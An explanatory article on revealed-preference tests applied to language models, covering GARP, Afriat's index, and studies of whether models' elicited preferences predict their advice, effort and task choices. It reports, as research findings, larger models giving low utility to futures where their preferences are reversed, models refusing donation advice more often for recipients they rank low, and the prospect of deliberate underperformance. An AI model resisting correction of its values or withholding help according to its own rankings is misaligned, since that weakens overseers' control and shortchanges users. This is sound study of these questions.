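Suppose apples cost €2 and pears €1, and a shopper spends €10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. A basket of 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost €8, leaving €2 for more fruit. The next week, apples cost €1 and pears €2, and the shopper spends €10 on 2 apples and 4 pears, when the first basket would have cost €8. The shopper has now revealed a preference for each basket over the other. If the shopper always prefers more fruit, no stable preference can explain both purchases.

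In general, write $x_t$ for the basket bought at prices $p_t$, and $p_t \cdot x_s$ for what another basket $x_s$ would have cost at those prices. The purchase directly reveals a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$ if

$$p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t.$$

Preferences can also follow from a chain, as when $x_t$ beats a third basket that beats $x_s$. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if $x_t$ beats $x_s$, directly or through a chain, then $x_t$ was not strictly cheaper than $x_s$ when the shopper bought $x_s$. The fruit purchases violate GARP because the preferred basket cost €8 when the shopper spent €10 on the other one.

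#### How far budgets must shrink

Even a small slip violates the axiom, so economists also measure the size of the violation. The usual measure is Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, economists multiply every budget by a number $e$ between 0 and 1 and count a basket as rejected only if the shopper could have afforded it on the smaller budget. The index is the largest $e$ at which no contradiction remains. In the fruit example, each rejected basket cost €8 out of a budget of €10, so the contradiction lasts until $10e$ falls to 8, and the index is 0.8. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) likens an index of 0.95 to the consumer throwing away 5% of the budget.

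The worst contradiction determines the score. A shopper who makes the fruit mistake once in 25 purchases gets the same 0.8 as one who makes it every other week. Another measure is how much money a trader could make from the inconsistency. The trader could buy each basket in the week when it costs €8 and sell it to the shopper in the week when they pay €10 for it, earning a total of €4 on the shopper's €20 of spending.

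#### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. That function can always be chosen so that it rises with every good, has no jumps, and is concave, which roughly means that it favours mixed baskets over extreme ones. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that this is useful for testing language models because the test needs no correct answers, and if a model passes, no other test of the same choices can show them to be inconsistent with utility maximisation.

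The theorem doesn't identify which utility function the chooser has, because many functions usually fit the same choices. Suppose a shopper spends €10 on 2 apples and 6 pears when apples cost €2 and pears €1, and €10 on 6 apples and 2 pears when the prices are swapped. If both fruits then cost €1, the shopper could spend €10 on 5 of each or on 8 apples and 2 pears, and in either case some utility function would fit all three purchases. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have a terrible objective.

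### Budget tasks for GPT

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave tasks of this kind to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each experiment, the model had to divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different exchange rates. There were four experiments, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets, a payment now and one in a month, money for the model and for another participant, and meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

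They also changed the format in two ways. One version inverted the prices, replacing "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit". The other offered 11 ready-made divisions of the points instead of letting the model name its own. The table shows the average efficiency index:

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT, prices inverted | GPT, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
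| Now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT scored higher than people in the original format, and the test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP. But GPT's scores fell after inverting how the prices were stated, which left every affordable combination the same and should not have affected a model that was weighing the goods. People's scores also fell in some domains, but by less than GPT's.

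The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated from the consistent answers offer a clue. They fitted a utility function that amounts to

$$U(x, y) = \alpha x^{\rho} + (1 - \alpha) y^{\rho},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on one good and $\rho$ describes how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other when prices change. For people, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 across the four domains and $\rho$ from 0.33 to 0.98. For GPT, $\alpha$ was between 0.50 and 0.51 in every domain and $\rho$ between 0.47 and 0.52. It would be a strange coincidence if GPT's attitudes to risk, waiting, generosity and tomatoes all produced the same two numbers.

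A simple rule would produce these results. If $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are both exactly 0.5, the chooser divides the points in proportion to the exchange rates. For example, when a point buys 0.9 units of one good or 0.3 of the other, 75 points go to the first and 25 to the second. GPT may have been roughly applying this rule to the numbers in the prompt, whatever goods they described. The rule never violates GARP, so it would earn a perfect score.

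With inverted prices, the same rule would put more points into the more expensive good and buy equal quantities of both at any prices. In that format, GPT's purchases of risky assets and of present and future payments did almost stop responding to price. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because buying equal quantities also satisfies GARP and GPT's scores fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT reverts to familiar phrases such as "50-50 split" when the format is unusual. Splitting the points evenly every time would also satisfy GARP, however, so GPT was probably switching between rules or answering erratically.

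### What later models show

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 on both. The two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.953 and 0.980 on risk and slightly higher on sharing.

The small models were still sensitive to format. When Wang and colleagues put all 25 decisions in one prompt instead of asking for them one by one, Qwen's score on risk fell to 0.739 and Llama's score on sharing fell to 0.756. Offering a list of options also lowered both small models' scores. Neither change substantially lowered the scores of GPT-4o or DeepSeek, so the larger models no longer showed GPT-3.5's difficulty with listed options. The main experiments did not include inverted prices, which had caused GPT-3.5's lowest score.

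Telling the models to act as a mathematician or an elderly person, for example, did not affect their consistency, but it often changed their choices in other games, such as how much money to share. A model can therefore express different preferences while being equally consistent, as one would expect from Afriat's theorem. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

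Tests on choices between investment portfolios give similar results for newer models. Buchanan and Foster measured how often three choices fit a single ranking and found scores from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. But the models did not satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option leave the relative odds of choosing the first two unchanged. For example, a model that picks A three times as often as B should still do so when C is available. The standard logit model assumes this condition, so weights estimated from pairs may mispredict what a language model picks from more than two options.

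*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of these tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends using the tests to diagnose a trained system, not to establish the kind of stable utility function economists use to judge welfare. That seems right for GPT-3.5, whose apparent utility function no longer held when the prices in the prompt were written differently.

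### Why economists distrust hypothetical answers

A budget task in a prompt has the form of a revealed-preference experiment, with prices, a limited budget and a choice. Afriat's theorem applies to the answers as it would to supermarket receipts. But nobody receives the chosen goods, so the answers are stated preferences even when they are consistent.

People tend to name higher prices when they don't have to pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared hypothetical and actual payments in 28 studies and found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual of 1.35, with much higher ratios in some studies. The form of the question also matters. *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains that people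 asked to name a price often inflate it, while people offered a particular price may take it as a hint of what the product is worth.

#### Making honesty pay

One remedy is an incentive-compatible format, such as the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism for a single good. The respondent states the most they would pay for an item, such as a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated amount, the respondent buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise, there is no sale.

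The stated amount determines whether the respondent buys, but not what they pay. If the mug is worth €6 to them and they say €8, they may have to pay €7. If they say €4, they miss the chance to buy it for €5. Suppose that every price from €0 to €10 is equally likely. Someone who values the mug at $v$ and states $s$ can expect to gain

$$\frac{1}{10}\int_0^s (v - p)\,dp = \frac{1}{10}\left(vs - \frac{s^2}{2}\right),$$

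which is highest at $s = v$. For the €6 mug, the truth brings an expected €1.80, while saying €4 or €8 brings €1.60. The penalty for being €2 out is only 20 cents, so the mechanism rewards honesty but does not force anyone to think hard about the answer.

Real sales are often impractical, and Hofstetter and colleagues give the examples of products that don't exist yet and expensive goods such as cars and houses. For public goods such as clean rivers, surveys can instead aim for consequentiality, meaning that the answers might affect what happens. For example, voting on a water tax is free, but a household has a reason to take the vote seriously if the government might act on the result.

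#### What these remedies would require of a model

A researcher can easily describe the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in a prompt and have software draw the price. But the mechanism works only if the respondent wants the mug and wants to keep the money. Economists can take for granted that people want to keep money. An experiment on a model is partly meant to find out whether the model wants anything, and points in a prompt disappear when the conversation ends.

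Wang and colleagues are less worried about misreporting, arguing that models may have no utility of their own to pursue and are therefore less likely to misreport it. But an answer can be systematically wrong without a motive, for example because training rewarded modest or agreeable replies. They also found that removing the promise of a hypothetical payment had no substantial effect on the models' consistency. That test compared an imaginary payment with no payment, so it cannot show what effect a real stake would have.

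Alexander and Kling translate the economists' concerns into questions that researchers can test on models. For incentive compatibility, they ask whether the format rewards telling users what they want to hear. A researcher could vary which answer the user seems to hope for and check whether the model's valuation shifts to match. For consequentiality, they ask whether a model behaves differently when it believes the stakes are real. A researcher could test this by telling the model that somebody will act on its advice.

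That test depends on the model believing the message, and developers often test models with invented scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8's answers to Anthropic's welfare questions, for example, depended on how credible the offer seemed. A researcher who wants the answers to have consequences would have to carry out the model's choices and give it some reason to expect that they will be carried out.

Stakes are easier to arrange when a model acts for somebody else. If an assistant books a hotel room with a user's money, the choice is real and the user pays for it. Such bookings could show whether the assistant spends money the way its survey answers suggest. They would still not strictly be the assistant's own revealed preferences, because the assistant loses nothing if the booking is bad. Experiments that make an outcome depend on how well the model performs a task come closer to giving it a stake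 of its own.

### Fifteen instruments and three games

Even without real stakes, a researcher can check whether different kinds of choice imply the same preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares standard preference questions with games in which the outcome also depends on another player, using Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

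The researchers used fifteen instruments containing 220 menus of options. Ten of the instruments come from earlier research and include choices between two ways of dividing money with a passive recipient. The researchers designed the other five, including a price list that offers either tokens for the model or a donation to an environmental cause.

The games last one to five rounds, with ten new tokens per round. In the public goods game, contributing leaves the player with fewer tokens but the pair with more in total. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of what they kept if their combined contribution is too small. In the third game, both players draw on a shared resource that can collapse. The partner is a program whose rule is given in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to guess how the partner will respond.

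#### Separating preferences from lapses

To compare the two settings, Abels and colleagues describe both with one utility function. If $X$ is the model's payoff, $Y$ the other player's and $E$ the environmental outcome, then up to a constant factor

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1 - \theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}|X - Y| + \theta_{env}E.$$

$\theta_m$ is the weight on money, $\theta_a$ is the share of that weight given to the other player's payoff, $\theta_{eq}$ measures dislike of inequality, and $\theta_{env}$ measures concern for the environment.

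They don't assume that the model always picks the option with the highest utility. For the fifteen instruments, the probability of picking option $j$ is

$$P(j) = (1 - \epsilon)\frac{e^{\beta U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta U_k}} + \frac{\epsilon}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of options. The precision $\beta$ describes how closely choices follow utility, and $\epsilon$ is the rate of lapses, in which the model picks at random. For the games, the researchers add a tendency to repeat the last move, a lower weight on future rounds, and a chance of ignoring those rounds altogether. They then estimate the preferences and the mistakes together.

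#### Two sets of preferences

When the prompt didn't tell the models what to value, all three put about as much weight on the other person's payoff as on their own in the instruments, but their weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero in every game. They also put a high weight on the environment in the instruments and a lower one in every game. Dislike of inequality played almost no role in either setting.

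Abels and colleagues then used the preferences from the instruments to predict choices in the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted, so poor planning can't explain the whole gap.

The gap has possible causes other than a difference between what a model says and what it does. The environmental outcome in the instruments is usually money for a stated cause, while in the games it is a number of environmental units, and a model could reasonably value these differently. The researchers also used only one description of each game, and earlier experiments found that wording and task can shift a model's choices. In both settings the tokens exist only in the prompt, so the gap doesn't show that the instruments failed to match revealed preferences.

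In a second experiment, Abels and colleagues gave the models known priorities through 24 character descriptions, such as one of a character who cares only about the environment, and checked whether the estimates recovered those priorities. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.83 for the instruments and 0.87 to 0.92 for the games. The estimates captured broad priorities but not finer differences. In the games, the estimated weight on money averaged 0.47 for characters meant to give it one third and 0.48 for those meant to give it one half.

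The instruments seem biased towards the environment. They gave characters with no environmental concern an average environmental weight of 0.21, compared with 0.03 in the games. The games have problems too, since the purely environmental character's weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

Estimates from one game generally predicted the model's most likely choice in the others at least as well as a benchmark that knew the character's intended priorities and assumed optimal play. This is good evidence that the games capture something stable about how these models play such games.

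### One set of choices, many explanations

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate preferences from mistakes in a unique way. The formula shows why. Suppose a model picks the better of two options 80% of the time. The table gives three explanations and what each predicts if the difference in utility between the options doubles:

| Lapse rate | Precision × utility gap | Share now | Share if the gap doubles |
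|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% |
| 20% | 1.95 | 80% | 88% |
| 40% | unlimited | 80% | 80% |

In the top row, the model has a mild preference and never lapses. In the bottom row, it lapses 40% of the time and otherwise always picks the better option. We can't tell these cases apart from a single share, but we can by varying the gap between the options, provided the lapse rate stays the same.

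Other ambiguities remain however much the researcher varies the options. The unit of utility is again arbitrary, which is why Abels and colleagues require the weights to add up to one. Reversing the signs of both the weights and the precision also leaves every probability the same, so a model that likes money and usually picks the better option is indistinguishable from one that dislikes money and usually picks the worse option. The researchers exclude the second by assuming that precision and the weight on money are never negative, which is sensible but can't be inferred from the choices.

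Indifference points avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on the precision, the lapse rate or the temperature. But mistakes that favour one side, such as a habit of saying yes, do shift them.

Failing to look ahead is a mistake of that kind. Suppose the partner in the public goods game copies the model's previous contribution. A selfish player who plans ahead may contribute to receive more later, and a generous player who ignores later rounds may contribute just as much out of concern for the partner. Their choices can match until the last round, when only the generous player still has a reason to contribute.

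## Do elicited preferences predict what a model does?

In the games that Abels and colleagues used, a model still picks from a short list of options. But most of a language model's work consists of tasks like translating, writing reports and correcting code, usually without anybody asking what it prefers. If the utilities fitted to its choices describe goals, those goals should affect how it does these tasks too.

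### From A or B to an open question

Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking models questions without listing the options. In one, the model had to say which single painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of cases. Picking at random from ten paintings would do so 10% of the time.

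So the rankings don't depend on the letters A and B. But the model is still naming the best option, just in a different format. It might name the museum's most famous painting both times only because that painting gets the most praise in its training text. Matching answers to nearly the same question can't establish that the utilities guide anything else, though Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

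### Writing for a prize

People usually work harder for an outcome they care about. Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

Utilities fitted to each model's forced choices, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues, correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. The outcomes were saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. For DeepSeek, saving 60 humans had a utility of 3.23 and saving one cockroach −1.96.

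Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. DeepSeek might write one essay to save 60 people and another on the same topic to save a cockroach. Three other models judged the two entries in both orders, without knowing which outcome each entry was written for.

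The judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked prize 51.2% of the time (95% interval: 48.7 to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for that entry.

The overall average is better evidence than the finding that none of the 28 combinations was positive. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, which left about 138 decided comparisons per combination. After the correction for making 28 tests, a combination needed a win rate of about 64% to count as positive, so the test would probably have missed a modest effect in any one combination. The average rules out an overall advantage of more than about 4 percentage points. If there is a small effect, it may be in grant abstracts, where the high-ranked prize won 53.8% of the time (interval 49.5 to 58.3%) and the abstracts were about five words longer.

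#### What did change the quality

A result near 50% would mean little if the judges couldn't tell good work from bad or if the models always wrote equally well. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran several other comparisons with the same tasks:

| First entry | Second entry | First entry preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize | Low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked prize | Standard prize (care at a children's hospital) | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
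| Standard prize, told to make every effort | Standard prize | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Standard prize, told "world-class" | Standard prize, told "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Telling the models to try harder improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. The failure reports became 66 words longer on average, and a separate model rated them higher on details such as how concrete their proposed fixes were. Calling the model a world-class essayist or translator instead of a skilled one had a smaller effect, mostly on essays.

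For the harmful prizes, the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject. Even after they excluded outright refusals, the remaining work was worse than work done with no prize. The drop was largest for grant abstracts, which won only 29.9% of their comparisons.

### Could the test have missed an incentive?

A model may realise that no sponsor exists. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, harmful prizes offered in similar prompts did change the work, but this is weak evidence that the models believed in the prizes, because a model trained to avoid harm may react to a harmful-sounding cause whether or not it expects anyone to fund it. Ackerman also reports that when the models reasoned before writing, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the prize at face value. That is better evidence, although a model's written reasoning may leave out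 what it has inferred. Whether the models believed in the prizes is still open, and researchers could look for signs of disbelief in a model's internal activity.

A direct instruction easily improved the models' work over the standard prompt, but high-ranked prizes did not. This largely rules out the possibility that the prizes failed because the models were already doing their best. That explanation is more plausible for the additional checks on coding and mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% for a high-ranked prize, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% for none. These checks add little evidence, because Ackerman says that even a strong exhortation had not raised scores on such benchmarks.

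A third objection is about what the result means, not whether it is correct. Post-training rewards good work no matter who benefits, so it may have removed a link between stakes and effort that exists in human writing. A nurse can care equally well for all her patients and still like some more than others. Models' preferences could likewise be real and affect other behavior, even though they don't affect effort. Testing models without post-training would help. Ajayi and colleagues collected choices from one in their ladder study, but Zhou and Ackerman did not test any, and this objection remains open.

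Larger gaps in utility between the prizes did not reliably produce larger differences in quality, so the lack of a clear effect may not be because the prizes were too similar. They could differ in the number of lives as well as in whose lives they were. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. The only hint of an effect is in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, where the high-ranked prize won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman attributes this to the political policies, where the models seem to have done worse work for policies they ranked very low, not better work for those they ranked high. That would resemble the response to harmful prizes. Strong aversion may therefore affect quality even if attraction doesn't, but the experiment can't show how strong the aversion would have to be.

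The selection of models also limits the conclusion. The researchers did not test the latest frontier models because of cost. No Claude or Gemini model wrote any of the entries, and the only OpenAI model was a small one. The study left out GPT-4o, whose exchange rates between lives prompted much of the concern.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared models' preferences with several kinds of behaviour. They tested five frontier models from two developers, without naming them. They measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients by asking about all 2,556 pairs. They also had the models rank half of the recipients directly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

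#### Advice

In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. All five models gave advice that closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The prompts did not tell the models to act on their preferences, but the question about pairs described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged them to.

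Preferences match paired advice as closely as the two ways of measuring preferences match each other, though the comparison is rough because the numbers of recipients differ. For these models, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" seem to be nearly the same question, so the advice is not very independent evidence of a goal. This result was not guaranteed, since Jee and Shaw found that models rank films differently when recommending them to a general audience. The match still matters for users, because people use these models for advice.

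The models also more often refused to give advice involving recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. For the most-preferred quarter of recipients, three of the models almost always explained a refusal by saying that donating is a personal decision. For the least-preferred quarter, they gave that reason for only 51 to 61% of refusals and cited neutrality much more often. A user who received one such refusal could not tell that it was related to the model's ranking. But the correlation doesn't prove that the ranking caused the refusals. If the low-ranked recipients are more controversial, caution about controversy could explain both the low rankings and the refusals.

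#### Performance

Slama and colleagues then gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages, taken from the BoolQ test, and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no significant relationship between preference and accuracy.

In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation between accuracy and preference was 0.64, but a correlation measures how consistently accuracy follows preference, not how much it changes. Before running the experiment, the researchers decided that an effect in only two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

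They found no significant effect on tasks that required several steps and tools, such as web research and computer security challenges. But they tried only the five most-preferred and five least-preferred recipients, with five runs of each task. For the 16 security challenges, that is 400 runs per group of recipients. Even if all the runs were independent, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of around 3 percentage points, so an effect as small as the one on BoolQ would have been too small to detect.

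Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects. Training for helpfulness may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect the model's work, or the preferences may be associations learned from text and may never have had much influence on the work. They think their results probably reflect learned associations, but neither experiment can distinguish between the two explanations. The first is more worrying, because suppressed preferences could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with weaker training for helpfulness.

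### Motivation and the choice of a task

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) report a closer link between models' stated motivation and their behavior. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation to do each of 1,305 tasks from 0 to 100. The models gave high ratings to explaining code and low ones to counting to a billion. When the models were asked again, their ratings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.88.

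In separate sessions, the models were told to read two tasks, choose one and carry it out. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. This is good evidence that the ratings predict choices in a new context. The researchers stopped each answer after the choice, before the work began, so the result isn't quite evidence about doing the tasks.

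In another experiment, the models carried out the tasks. Their ratings of the tasks correlated with the quality of their work (0.33 to 0.41), but these correlations compare different tasks. A model may rate a task highly because it predicts that it can do it well. For example, any judge would give a low score to an attempt at counting to a billion, however motivated the model was. Zhou and Ackerman's design avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

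Nahum and colleagues came closer to such a test by adding a sentence to the prompt. Promising $1,000 for success or threatening punishment raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task, but had mixed effects on the quality of their work. The models reliably did worse work when told that the task was too hard and there was no point in trying. That sentence is close to an instruction not to try, so the worse work doesn't show that the models had lost motivation.

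The models' ratings also resemble people's answers. The researchers asked one group of people how motivated a typical person would be to do 60 of the tasks, and another group how motivated an AI system would be. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the first group's answers and 0.39 with the second's. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do. They may have learned from human writing which activities sound appealing, and this could be enough to produce both the ratings and the choices.

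### Why a ranking can affect advice but not effort

Economists describe an incentive as something that changes how much effort is worth making. Suppose that effort $e$ gives a chance $p(e)$ of winning a prize and costs the worker $c(e)$. If winning is worth $V$ more to the worker than losing, the best level of effort is the one that maximises

$$p(e)\,V - c(e).$$

A larger $V$ normally justifies more effort, so a model should do better work for a prize it ranks high than for one it ranks low. If effort has no downside for a model, any positive $V$ justifies the maximum, and the two entries should be equally good. But then an instruction to try harder shouldn't help either, and it helped a great deal. The simplest explanation is that the prizes had almost no value in this sense to the models while they were writing, either because the models didn't believe the prizes were real or because nothing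 connects the ranking to the quality of the work.

A ranking can appear in a model's choices and advice but not in its effort without contradiction. A user who asks which of two charities to support is asking for a comparison, and a model that has learned to rank charities can use the ranking to answer. When a user asks for an essay, the instruction describes what a good one is. The prize is only background information, so the model can ignore it and still do what the user asked. The results of Nahum and colleagues fit this explanation because choosing between two tasks also calls for a comparison.

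A model's rankings may not predict every choice it makes. The preferences that Abels and colleagues measured with standard questions did not fully carry over to their games. Researchers therefore need to check whether measured preferences predict behavior for each kind of decision, even when they measure both through choices.

### Consequences for safety claims

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines when and why a model's self-reports predict its behaviour. If they did so reliably, short questionnaires would be an easy way to anticipate what a model will do. But a model's ranking alone does not show that it will pursue what it ranks highly.

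One example is corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes to one's values. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more likely to give such a future a low utility when the original preference was strong. The researchers call this pattern concerning but say it doesn't show that models actively resist changes. To test for resistance, one could ask a model to prepare training examples that would reverse one of its preferences, and check whether the examples are worse when the preference is strong.

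The rankings could still be harmful even though they don't affect effort. Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that seemingly misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern" is fair for the writing tasks they tested. But a model that works on its own for hours also makes many choices, such as which of two suppliers to use or which complaint to deal with first. Slama and colleagues' multi-step tasks varied only who would benefit from success, so they didn't test whether a ranking affects such choices.

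#### Bias without a motive

A bias in advice can cause harm even if the model has no goal. Suppose 100,000 people each plan to give £30 to one of two charities, and without advice half would choose each. If a model always recommends the first charity, and a fifth of the people who would have chosen the second follow its advice, £300,000 goes to the first charity instead of the second. The model doesn't have to plan or hide anything, so a search for deception or deliberate underperformance would find nothing. Comparing its advice across many pairs of charities would reveal the bias.

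*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) raises the same concern about personal advice. It warns that if models increasingly favour exploration, autonomy and opportunity over care and stable relationships, they may gradually change how large numbers of people make decisions. The paper leaves the effect on users to future research.

How much such a bias matters depends on whether people follow the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people donated £25.80 on average after talking to a language model, £28.30 after talking to a human adviser and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was significant, and the amount people planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave. But the estimates are imprecise, and the model's effect compared with no advice could be anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

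The participants also found the model's advice more in line with their initial opinion than the human advice. An adviser that mostly agrees with people does less to move them toward its own ranking. This agreement protects people less if they have no opinion yet, and not at all if an assistant makes the donation or purchase without asking.
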